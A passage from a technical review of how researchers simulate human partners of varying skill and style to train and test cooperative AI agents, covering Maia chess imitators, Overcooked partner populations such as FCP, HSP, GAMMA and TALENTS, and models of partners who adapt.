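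They describe the cut-offs as roughly what one person could score alone, though this can't be literally true of Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve a soup alone. A pair below the cut-off scored no better than a single player, perhaps because two beginners kept colliding or one of them barely moved. Such play is missing from both the training partner and the test partner. The appendix lists the cut-offs and the number of recordings kept, but not the number removed, so readers can't tell how much of the range is missing. The people who later test the agents may well fall in the missing part, since about half the participants in the GAMMA study called themselves novices at Overcooked.

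Sorting the remaining players by skill would produce groups too small to be of much use. The 16 recordings contain 32 players, which leaves 16 in each half after the split into training and test sets, so three skill groups would have about five players each.

### Maia and its rating bands

Chess has the data that Overcooked lacks. Players on the free website Lichess had already played more than a billion games by 2020, and each player has a rating that rises or falls after every game. Under the Elo system, on which such ratings are based, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

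$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict a human chess player's next move. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players rated in the same 100-point band, with bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia's input also includes the last six moves by each player, so it is a history-reading proxy with a short memory. The paper measures move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. The test excluded opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

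| Training band | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Accuracy falls on both sides of the peak. The 1900 model matched only 46% of 1100-rated players' moves. Most models in the table also peak slightly above the band they learned from. One likely reason is that players in a band make different mistakes, and a model's top choice filters many of them out.

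McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested the usual way of making a weak chess program, which is to limit a strong one. Versions of the engine Stockfish that could look only a few moves ahead matched 33–41% of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. They also tried partially trained versions of Leela, an engine that learns by self-play. The weakest version matched at most 26% of human moves and the strongest at most 46%, and no version was much better at predicting one skill level than another. A weakened engine may therefore lose as often as a beginner but play differently. The same may be true of the early training checkpoints that Overcooked researchers use as weaker partners.

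### One model for every rating

With nine separate models, neighboring bands can disagree erratically. The 1300 model may find the right move in a position where the 1400 model blunders. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It turns each of 11 rating categories into a learned list of numbers and adds these to the queries of its attention layers, which determine how much weight each feature of the position gets:

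$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W.$$

Here $Q$ comes from the position, $e_a$ and $e_o$ represent the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The model can therefore predict different moves for the same position at different ratings. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating did so up to 6% of the time.

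Maia-2 matched 51.7% of moves by players rated up to 1600, 54.2% between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9% above 2000. The average, 53.3%, is almost two points above the best single Maia model. That comparison slightly overstates Maia-2's advantage, because the earlier models were meant to be chosen by rating. Using the best of three Maia models (1100, 1500 and 1900) for each group gives 52.4%. The larger gain was in consistency. Maia-2's probability of playing the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate models.

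Later models raised accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues' model, Allie, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes the current position and the seven before it as input. On the same 884,049 positions from fast games, the Maia model for the nearest rating band matched 51.6% of human moves, Maia-2 matched 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. No model could reach 100%, because even one person doesn't always play the same move in a given position.

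Maia-3 also does without rating categories. It represents a rating $k$ as a blend of two learned vectors,

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000},$$

so a player rated 1500 is 70% "weak" and 30% "strong", and one rated 1510 is very slightly different.

Maia-3's predictions are less reliable for the best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves and combines it with evaluations from Stockfish. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast games by players rated above 3000, but made almost no difference for those rated between 2500 and 2800.

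Even a perfect model of a rating band would describe a group rather than a person. Carlson reports that fitting Maia to one player's games improves accuracy by four to five points but takes at least 5,000 of those games. Carlson also reports that a newer method, from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), starts from models of similar players and needs only about 20 games. So people with the same rating differ enough to measure, and sorting by skill does not remove the error that comes from averaging over those differences.

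### Novice moves without a novice's knowledge

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Maia-2 when its rating setting is lowered. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity.

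The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. At a low setting, the network's internal activity still encoded the threat, but the move it produced usually didn't address it. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns that activity into moves, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

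Tang and colleagues had found, however, that probes could recover an engine's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher settings. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, so they don't cover planning several moves ahead.

A proxy that simulates a beginner may stop playing like one in unusual positions, which is a problem for testing agents. A real beginner who overlooks a threat may not understand it at all, whereas the proxy has the information available. An agent with an unusual style might therefore lead the proxy into positions where it suddenly plays well, even if the proxy matches the moves in recorded games.

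### Whether the imitators play at the right strength

If a proxy set to 1500 is a good stand-in for 1500-rated people, it should win about half its games against them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 fast games on Lichess with 2,412 people. They grouped the people into 200-point rating ranges, estimated each program's rating in each range, and measured how far that estimate was from the people's average rating.

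| Program | Move-matching accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 51.6% | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie | 55.7% | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A 146-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 70–30, and a 49-point gap to about 57–43. Maia and plain Allie were roughly the right strength for opponents rated below 2100 but far too weak for the strongest opponents. Maia has no band above 1900, which partly explains its result, but Allie was set to its opponent's rating and did no better.

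Rare mistakes may account for much of the shortfall. If an imitator has a 1% chance of a serious blunder on each move, about a third of its 40-move games will contain at least one. The third program in the table guards against this by looking ahead before it moves, and it looks further when it predicts that a person would think for longer. This raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 points but cut the average gap by more than half. As with the Hanabi agents, accuracy on single moves predicts playing strength poorly.

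These people were opponents, not partners, and they knew they were playing a program. The study shows that an imitator can be about as strong as people of a given rating. None of the works cited here has tested whether an agent's score with a rating-matched proxy predicts its score with human partners of that rating.

### Agents built to work with a weaker partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set up two team versions of chess in which each side pairs a strong program (the senior) with a weak one (the junior). The junior was Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and they can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with it.

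The opposing senior was always Leela, playing at a superhuman level with an identical junior. Hamade and colleagues built three seniors to beat it:

- *Tree* looks ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- *Expector* has models of the other players. In tag team, it considers all four possibilities for who makes the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its junior might make with each type of piece.
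- *Attuned* starts as Leela and trains further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each senior's share of the points against Leela's team, where 50% is an even match. The paper gives two slightly different values for some hand-and-brain results, so the table shows those results as ranges.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela (tag-team version) |
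|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0–56.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three beat Leela's team, although they lose badly to Leela when they play alone. Weakness alone doesn't explain the team wins, because Maia did terribly as a senior.

In tag team, the expector lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela, but its junior lost 0.84 points less than Leela's junior. Some of this difference came from setting traps for the opposing junior, which has no equivalent in a purely cooperative game like Overcooked. A version of the expector that only tried to help its own junior still scored 57.0%, while one that only set traps scored 62.5%.

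These seniors were designed for a known partner, so Hamade and colleagues also tested them with a different junior. Seniors designed for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when paired with Maia 1100. Seniors designed for Maia 1100 often lost when paired with Maia 1900. The tree senior scored 41.5% in tag team, and the attuned senior scored 37.5% in hand and brain. The researchers suspect that seniors designed for the weaker junior take risks to exploit its mistakes, and that these risks backfire when a stronger player doesn't make those mistakes. When a partner's skill is uncertain, overestimating it may be safer than underestimating it.

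They also tried 23 juniors, each imitating one real person rated between 1400 and 1900. An expector that used the nearest generic Maia as its model scored a median of 53.3% and was significantly better than Leela in 18 of the 23 cases. For two other individuals, it scored 57% and 53% with a generic model, but 68% and 66.5% with a model of that individual. The agent therefore lost most of the benefit when it knew only its partner's approximate rating.

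The last test used a weakened Stockfish as the junior, which was as strong as Maia 1100 but had a very different style. The expector and the attuned senior designed for Maia both scored 44% with it, so it wasn't a substitute for Maia despite its equal skill.

No people took part in any of these games, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work. The results show that agents can adapt to Maia's weaknesses, but it is unknown whether this adaptation helps a person with a similar rating.

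### Inferring what a partner can do

An agent rarely knows its partner's skill in advance, and most tasks have no rating to look up. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) have the agent infer the partner's skill from a few shared tasks. They describe a partner by a list of $D$ yes-or-no capabilities, $c \in \{0,1\}^D$, such as the ability to carry a bulky object. If a partner attempts an action that requires a capability it lacks, the action has no effect.

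After each task, the agent samples several candidate lists, simulates how the team would have done the task under each one, and compares the simulations with what happened. It gives more weight to the lists that fit best and uses the resulting estimate to divide up the next task. The list describes the person, not the task, so the agent can reuse it for other tasks. In simulations, the method found partners' hidden capabilities within a few tasks, made fewer plans that the partner couldn't carry out, and adjusted when capabilities changed.

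People's abilities are harder to infer because people don't always do what a planner would. If a partner leaves a heavy pot for the agent, and the agent assumes that anyone able to lift it would do so, the agent will conclude after one such task that the partner can't. But if able partners lift the pot only 60% of the time, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that the partner is able, that probability falls to 29% after one such task and 6% after three.

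Tisnikar and colleagues encountered this problem in 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, where the players' behavior often differed from any single optimal plan. So they developed a second version that compares each candidate list with a varied set of plausible plans, and its estimates for these people were substantially better. This analysis used existing recordings, so it doesn't show whether the people would have done better with an agent that used the estimates.

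The formal model assumes that a partner's capabilities stay the same throughout the series of tasks. That is reasonable for whether someone can reach a high shelf, but less so for the skills of a beginner, who may fail at something in the first round and manage it in the third. Capabilities in the model are also yes-or-no, which leaves out the difference between doing something slowly and doing it well.

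### From rating bands to a learning path

A rating band describes many players at one point in their development, while a person may pass through several bands. Tang and colleagues want Maia-2 to capture how people improve, and its smoother predictions look more like steady progress than those of nine separate models. But they trained it on games sorted by rating, without tracking which players improved. None of the works cited here follows the same players from one band to the next.

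The two can differ greatly. For example, players might come in two types. Settled players bring their queen out early in 80% of games and seldom improve, while ambitious players do so in 20% of games and rise quickly. If settled players make up three-quarters of the 1100 band and one-quarter of the 1500 band, the habit appears in 65% of games at 1100 and 35% at 1500. A model whose play changes smoothly between the bands seems to show people giving up the habit as they improve, although no player in the example has changed how often they do it.

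Ratings also measure general chess skill, so they leave out what people learn about a particular partner. A modeler could still imitate practice by raising a proxy's rating setting a little after each round, which Maia-3's continuous scale makes easy. The proxy would then improve at a preset rate, whatever the agent did. But a person might learn quickly with an agent that leaves them room to try things, and hardly at all with one that does all the work.

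## Populations of simulated partners

Sorting players by skill takes far more recordings than most researchers have. Another way to prepare an agent for different people is to train it with many different simulated partners, in the hope that each real person will resemble some of them.

### Training for an average over partners

Suppose each training round begins with a random draw of a partner policy $\pi_P$ from a distribution $D$. The agent's goal is to maximize its average score over these partners:

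$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P \sim D}\big[S(\pi, \pi_P)\big].$$

If $D$ is a population of $n$ equally likely partners, this is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S(\pi, \pi_i)$, which has the same form as the average over real people in the earlier discussion of averaging error. The agent isn't told which partner it has drawn, but if its network has memory, it can often infer this from the partner's moves.

In the earlier Coordination Ring example, copying the partner's last choice gained nothing with a single blended clone. But it earns more reward in a population where each partner keeps to its own direction, so reinforcement learning can discover it.

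The share of each type of partner in the population also affects what the agent learns. Suppose one policy scores 100 with most partners but 0 with those who insist on making tomato soup, while another scores 90 with everyone. The first policy has the higher average whenever the tomato-soup partners make up less than 10% of the population. So an agent trained to maximize its average score may not learn to work with a rare type of partner, even if the population includes it.

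### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest way to get different partners is to repeat self-play with different random seeds. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents this way, varying only their starting weights. Because the agents learned separately, they could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or counterclockwise around a loop.

To vary skill as well, the researchers kept three saved versions (checkpoints) of each agent: one from before training, one from when it had reached about half its final score, and one from the end of training. They froze the resulting 96 partners and trained a new agent with memory as a best response to the whole set. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play (FCP).

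The table shows how many soups the new agent and its partner delivered in 540 timesteps, averaged over the five kitchens, depending on which partners the agent had trained with.

| Training partners | With a cloned human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three checkpoints each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 finished agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 finished agents with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

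The weaker checkpoints made the biggest difference. A population of four agents with checkpoints (12 partners in total) led to 8.4 deliveries with the cloned human, compared with 4.7 for 32 finished agents. Increasing the population beyond 32 agents with checkpoints brought little improvement.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people through Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each kitchen, with agents in random order, and earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, together as a population, or with a cloned partner (p < .001 for each). FCP without the weaker checkpoints also did significantly worse than the full version. People preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with a clone was only just significant (p = .047).

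The clone in this comparison was trained on little data. The researchers recorded five games per kitchen and used half of the data for the training partner, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used for theirs. The study shows that a population can beat a clone made from a few recordings, but not that it can beat human data in general.

### Partners with private preferences

Self-play agents with different seeds all try to maximize the game's score, so a population of them may lack strategies that people use for other reasons. *PopGen* (2026) shows that an agent trained with such a population (FCP) can struggle with a partner that does only part of the job. When the partner filled and started the pots but never served, the FCP agent served 3.0 soups per round, compared with 5.6 for an ordinary self-play agent and 8.1 for an agent trained with PopGen's more varied population. When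 the partner served soups but never fetched onions, the FCP and self-play agents did almost nothing.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) to address this problem. In its motivating example, a kitchen called Distant Tomato, onion soup and tomato soup are worth the same but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in the FCP population learned to cook only onion soup. The agent trained with them therefore ignored a partner fetching tomatoes and added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

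HSP gives each simulated partner a private reward based on game events:

$$R_w(s, a^A, a^P) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a^A, a^P).$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, such as putting an onion in a pot, and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. In the onion-only kitchens, the weight for putting an onion in a pot is −10, 0 or 10, and the weight on the game's own reward is 0 or 1. A partner with a weight of −10 will avoid putting onions in pots even if this lowers the team's score.

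The researchers build the population and train the agent as follows:

1. They draw 36 sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, they train two players together. One maximizes the private reward and the other maximizes the game's score. They keep the first as a biased partner.
3. They count how often each biased partner triggers each event and keep 18 partners with very different counts.
4. They add 18 partners that do pursue the game's score, from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which rewards a population for varied behavior.
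5. They train the final agent with these 36 partners to maximize the game's score.

Removing near-duplicates in the third step seemed to help. With a cloned test partner in Counter Circuit, the final agent scored about 107 in either starting position, but 80 and 89 when the researchers kept all 36 biased partners alongside the 18 others. They attribute the lower scores to the duplicates, but an agent trained with only the 36 unfiltered partners scored 94 and 100, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation. The larger population may have been harder to learn from in the same training time.

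For the study with people, the researchers assigned 60 volunteers, over 90% of them new to Overcooked, to five kitchens. Each volunteer first played freely with four agents, without a time limit, and ranked them. They then played 24 rounds for points, six with each agent. The researchers slowed the agents down to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials had felt they could contribute little.

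All four agents scored similarly in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, teams with the HSP agent averaged over 155 points, about one soup more than teams with the next best, the MEP agent. In a new kitchen with three pots, teams with the HSP agent averaged 383, versus 317 to 324 for the others, partly because it collected soup from a middle pot that the other agents often ignored. In Distant Tomato, only the HSP agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained some. People also ranked it first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they preferred the MEP agent.

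Biswas and colleagues found the opposite order with people in Counter Circuit. One possible reason is the free play, though the two studies differ in many other details. The HSP volunteers had time to learn what each agent could do before their scores counted, and an agent that can take onions from the middle counter is more useful to someone who already knows it can.

### What cloned models leave out

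The HSP paper compared people with the 2019 cloned models by plotting each player's game as a point whose coordinates were the player's share of the onion placements and share of the deliveries. A player who places every onion but never delivers would be at (1, 0), and one who does half of each job would be at (0.5, 0.5).

Averaging could explain why the clones' points cover only part of the area the people's points cover. A model that blends players who cook with players who serve will tend to do some of both.

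In this informal comparison, the researchers judge the overlap by eye, and two shares leave out many differences between players, such as the routes they take. But a clone that rarely specializes gives an agent little practice with people who do, and testing the agent with that clone can't show whether it copes with them.

### Learning a space of partner styles

FCP and HSP produce a finite list of partners, while a person's style may fall anywhere between theirs. GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, learns a continuous range of styles and draws new partners from it.

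The method starts with recorded games, either between members of a simulated population (100,000 games in the experiments) or between people. A network called the encoder reads a player's game $\tau$ and summarizes their style as 16 numbers, $z$. A second network, the decoder, receives $z$ and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. This arrangement is a variational autoencoder. Training minimizes

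$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)} \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t}) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder, $\tau_{<t}$ is the game before action $a_t$, and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is a standard normal distribution. (The published formula lacks the first minus sign, apparently by mistake.)

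The first term is the behavior cloning loss, except that the model also receives the player's style. It can therefore learn that players with one style walk clockwise and players with another walk counterclockwise, without blending the two. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could scatter the recorded styles far apart, and a random $z$ drawn from the gaps between them might make the decoder produce nonsensical actions.

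To train the agent, the researchers draw a new $z$ from the normal distribution at the start of each round, and the decoder plays as the corresponding partner throughout. Since the decoder takes the game so far as input, each partner is a history-reading proxy.

Many of these partners will play unlike people if the original games came from simulated agents. The researchers therefore run a small number of human recordings through the encoder, average the resulting styles to get $\bar z$, and draw from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. If the human recordings average 2 on one of the 16 numbers, the share of draws above 1 on that number rises from 16% to 84%. The researchers also train the decoder further on the human recordings.

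This shift moves the center of the distribution but keeps its spread and shape. If people's styles fall into two separate groups, $\bar z$ can lie between them, and the most likely partners may resemble neither group.

### When a cloned partner did better than a population

The GAMMA study tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. The table gives the average scores. The CoMeDi method looks for partners whose strategies work badly with one another, while guarding against deliberate sabotage.

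| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: direct | Multi-strategy Counter: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

"Direct" means that the agent trained with the population itself or, for human recordings, with a cloned model (PPO_BC). In the harder kitchen, GAMMA raised the MEP-based score significantly, from 64 to 88. The MEP-based gain in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.64). GAMMA also depends on what happens in the original games. No partner in the CoMeDi population used tomatoes in the harder kitchen, so GAMMA didn't learn to simulate one that did.

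In the harder kitchen, the best agent that didn't use GAMMA was PPO_BC, with 85 points. It outscored the FCP agent in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. GAMMA with human-biased sampling scored 93 in the harder kitchen, but its lead over PPO_BC was not significant (p = 0.43). The paper's text reports gains of 60% and 43% over the strongest competing agents in the two kitchens, but the scores in its table give gains of about 20% and 9%.

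The FCP population in this study came from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a cloned partner, that reduction lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1, so population size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The choice of kitchen seems more important. When there are several recipes, self-play partners may all miss a strategy that people use, while even a few human recordings can show it. MEP beat PPO_BC 76 to 54 in Counter Circuit, which also suggests that neither source of partners is always better.

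The researchers used a cloned test partner to compare agents that had trained only with simulated populations. They did not judge PPO_BC this way because an agent that has trained with one clone can easily exploit another without working well with people. Their results support this decision. When they did pair the agents with a cloned test partner, human-biased GAMMA scored no higher than PPO_BC, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 to PPO_BC's 54.

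### Recognizing a partner's style during a round

A GAMMA agent has to infer its partner's style implicitly, through its memory. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes this step explicit with a method called TALENTS. Like GAMMA, TALENTS learns a space of styles from simulated players' games, but it then groups the styles into clusters (11 in one kitchen). During training, the agent is given its partner's cluster, so it can learn a suitable response to each.

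With a new partner, the agent has to estimate the cluster. It gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$ and, at every timestep, checks how well each one predicted the partner's action. If cluster $c$ gave that action probability $p_c$, its loss is $\ell_c = -\log p_c$, and the update is

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

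The agent plays the response for the cluster with the highest weight. The first step shifts weight toward clusters that predict well, and $\eta$ controls how strongly. The second step moves some weight back to every cluster, so that no cluster's weight falls close to zero.

The second step matters when a partner changes. Suppose there are two clusters, and a partner's actions match the first for 100 timesteps and then the second. The matching cluster gives each action a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Without the second step ($\alpha = 0$), the new evidence takes 100 timesteps to cancel out the old. With the paper's settings, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the second cluster overtakes the first in two timesteps. But a couple of unusual moves can also change the agent's estimate.

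The researchers tested this by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a round with one that had different preferences. An agent without the second step failed to recognize the change and scored lower in the second half. Both partners were fixed, and the switch did not depend on the agent's actions.

For their study with people, the researchers collected data from 119 participants, then excluded those who were inactive or failed attention checks. Each person played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the population. The longer rounds gave the agents more time to adapt. The study did not include a swap. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (p < .05), and people rated it above the directly trained agent for trust and how smoothly the team worked.

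In simulation, TALENTS scored 57 in a version of Forced Coordination, while the directly trained agent scored 79. Both had trained with a population of partners with varied preferences. Some of these partners do little useful work, and an agent that can't serve a soup alone scores almost nothing with them, so it has little to learn from.

### More partners or more situations

Populations may help by exposing an agent to a wider range of states, which has little to do with partners' styles. Different partners leave the kitchen in different states, with plates on unusual counters or players in unusual places, and an agent that has never seen such a state may stop working.

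In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by varying the situations but not the training partners. They trained ten agents by self-play and repeatedly paired them with one another to collect states from their games. Each agent then continued to train only with itself, but started its rounds from these states. The table shows the average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with unfamiliar partners.

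| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | With the other agents | Varied starts: with itself | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in the original Overcooked are mostly due to unfamiliar states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The scores in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit support these conclusions well. But in Coordination Ring, agents still scored 71 points less with one another than with themselves. Two opposite directions work equally well in that kitchen, so some of the remaining difference is probably due to conventions.

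Other partners still had some influence in the experiment, because the starting states came from games between different agents. The experiment also had no human players. A person can do things that none of ten similar agents would and, unlike another agent from the experiment, has not practiced from the same starting states.

To create a harder test of coordination, the researchers designed new kitchens in which players may see different information. In some, only one player can see which recipe to make and must tell the other. Training with varied starts was not enough in two kitchens where the players had to work out a shared code during the round. Agents trained this way averaged −55 and −12 points with one another, since wrong deliveries cost points. FCP agents averaged 6 and 23, which is better but still poor. The researchers suggest that a larger population might have helped.

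Earlier, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, varied partners and starting states. They adapted unit testing from software engineering, in which programmers write small checks for particular cases. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious. For example, the agent should take over if its partner has stopped playing, and move if it is blocking a partner who is carrying soup.

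Starting training rounds from states in human recordings improved nearly all the test results. Average scores with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so the benefit would not have been visible from scores alone. Training with 20 cloned models instead of one improved both the test results and the scores. But training with a population of hand-written planners, which differed much more from one another, usually had no effect or made results worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that these partners were too varied for the agent to learn from.

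The 20 clones all came from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, so they hardly represented 20 kinds of people. They may have helped by making it harder for the agent to exploit any one clone's quirks. This would be a third way for populations to help, besides teaching an agent about different styles and exposing it to more situations. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests overall, while one of the hand-written planners passed at least 75% in each category.

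Tests with people could help separate these explanations if researchers recorded how teams fail. An agent in an unfamiliar situation tends to freeze or repeat a useless action, while one with a clashing convention keeps working but gets in the person's way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes a study with people that logs collisions and full games as well as ratings, which would make this analysis possible.

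### Different partners, but fixed ones

The partners in a population can differ widely from one another even if none of them changes over time. FCP freezes its partners, and GAMMA keeps the same $z$ for a whole round. HSP includes a proof that, for any policy that depends only on the current state, some private reward would lead a player to adopt it, but the proof doesn't cover people who change in response to the agent. Recent work often keeps the same design. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, trains its agent with one of 16 self-play agents in each round.

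Training with fixed partners can teach an agent the wrong response to people who adapt. Suppose two players in Coordination Ring have chosen opposite directions. The agent switches direction with probability $s$ and the partner with probability $q$. They match on the next try only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

$$m = s(1-q) + q(1-s).$$

| | Partner who never switches ($q = 0$) | Person who usually switches ($q = 0.8$) |
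|---|---|---|
| Agent that always switches ($s = 1$) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Agent that never switches ($s = 0$) | 0 | 0.8 |

If every partner in the population keeps to its own direction, training produces an agent that always switches direction. This agent does much worse than a stubborn one when paired with people who usually give way. A simulated partner that uses the history of play could learn to give way during a round, but only if the games used to build it included that behavior.

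Fixed partners also give an agent no reason to help people improve. Suppose an agent that does all the work scores 100 in every round. If it leaves some jobs to a beginner who learns, the team scores 80 at first but gains 15 points per round, for an average of 110 over five rounds. With a fixed beginner, sharing the work scores 80 every time, so the agent learns to do everything itself. Adding a fixed expert to the population would teach the agent to share work with experts, but the agent still wouldn't learn that a beginner can become an expert.

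These effects often have little time to appear in studies with people. In the 2026 Overcooked study by Zhang and colleagues, each participant played one round of 200 timesteps with each of six agents. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people played three games in a row with each agent, but each game was in a different kitchen. People can still improve during such sessions, as they did in the GAMMA study, but they have little chance to learn one agent's habits. To train an agent for longer partnerships, researchers would need some partners that learn from one round to the next and a reward based on the score over the whole series.

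## Proxies that adapt to the agent

A simulated partner that learns from one round to the next needs a rule for how its behavior changes. Researchers can write the rule themselves, fit it to recordings of people learning, or let the partner acquire it through reinforcement learning.

### Switching to the robot's way of working

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, wrote a simple rule called the bounded-memory adaptation model. It assumes that a task has a few possible strategies, called modes, and that a person who sees a robot following a different mode may switch to it. The probability of switching is the person's *adaptability*, $\alpha$:

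$$P(\text{next mode}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{for the robot's mode, } \mu_R \\ 1-\alpha & \text{for the person's own mode, } \mu_H \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_H$ are the modes that the robot and the person followed most often in the last $k$ steps. Earlier steps have no effect, which is why the model's name refers to bounded memory. The value of $\alpha$ ranges from 0, for a person who never gives way, to 1, for one who always does. The model also allows a small chance of a random action. The simplest version of this rule describes the person in the earlier Coordination Ring example, who switched direction with probability 0.5 after a mismatch.

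The robot estimates a new person's adaptability, $\alpha$, while working with them. In the experiments, $\alpha$ could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. When the person switches to the robot's mode, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $\alpha$. When the person refuses, it multiplies by $1-\alpha$. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all five values are equally likely at first, the robot's average estimate is 0.5. One refusal lowers it to 0.25, and a second lowers it to about 0.17.

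The robot uses this estimate to decide whether to insist. Suppose its mode is worth 4 points more than the person's, and each further step of disagreement loses 0.8 points. Insisting at the start gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 points on average, well above the 0.8-point penalty. After one refusal the expected gain is 1 point, so the robot tries again. After two it is about 0.67 points, so the robot gives in. The real robot computes a full plan in advance and treats the person's adaptability as a hidden part of the state, but the tradeoff is the same.

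### The table-carrying experiments

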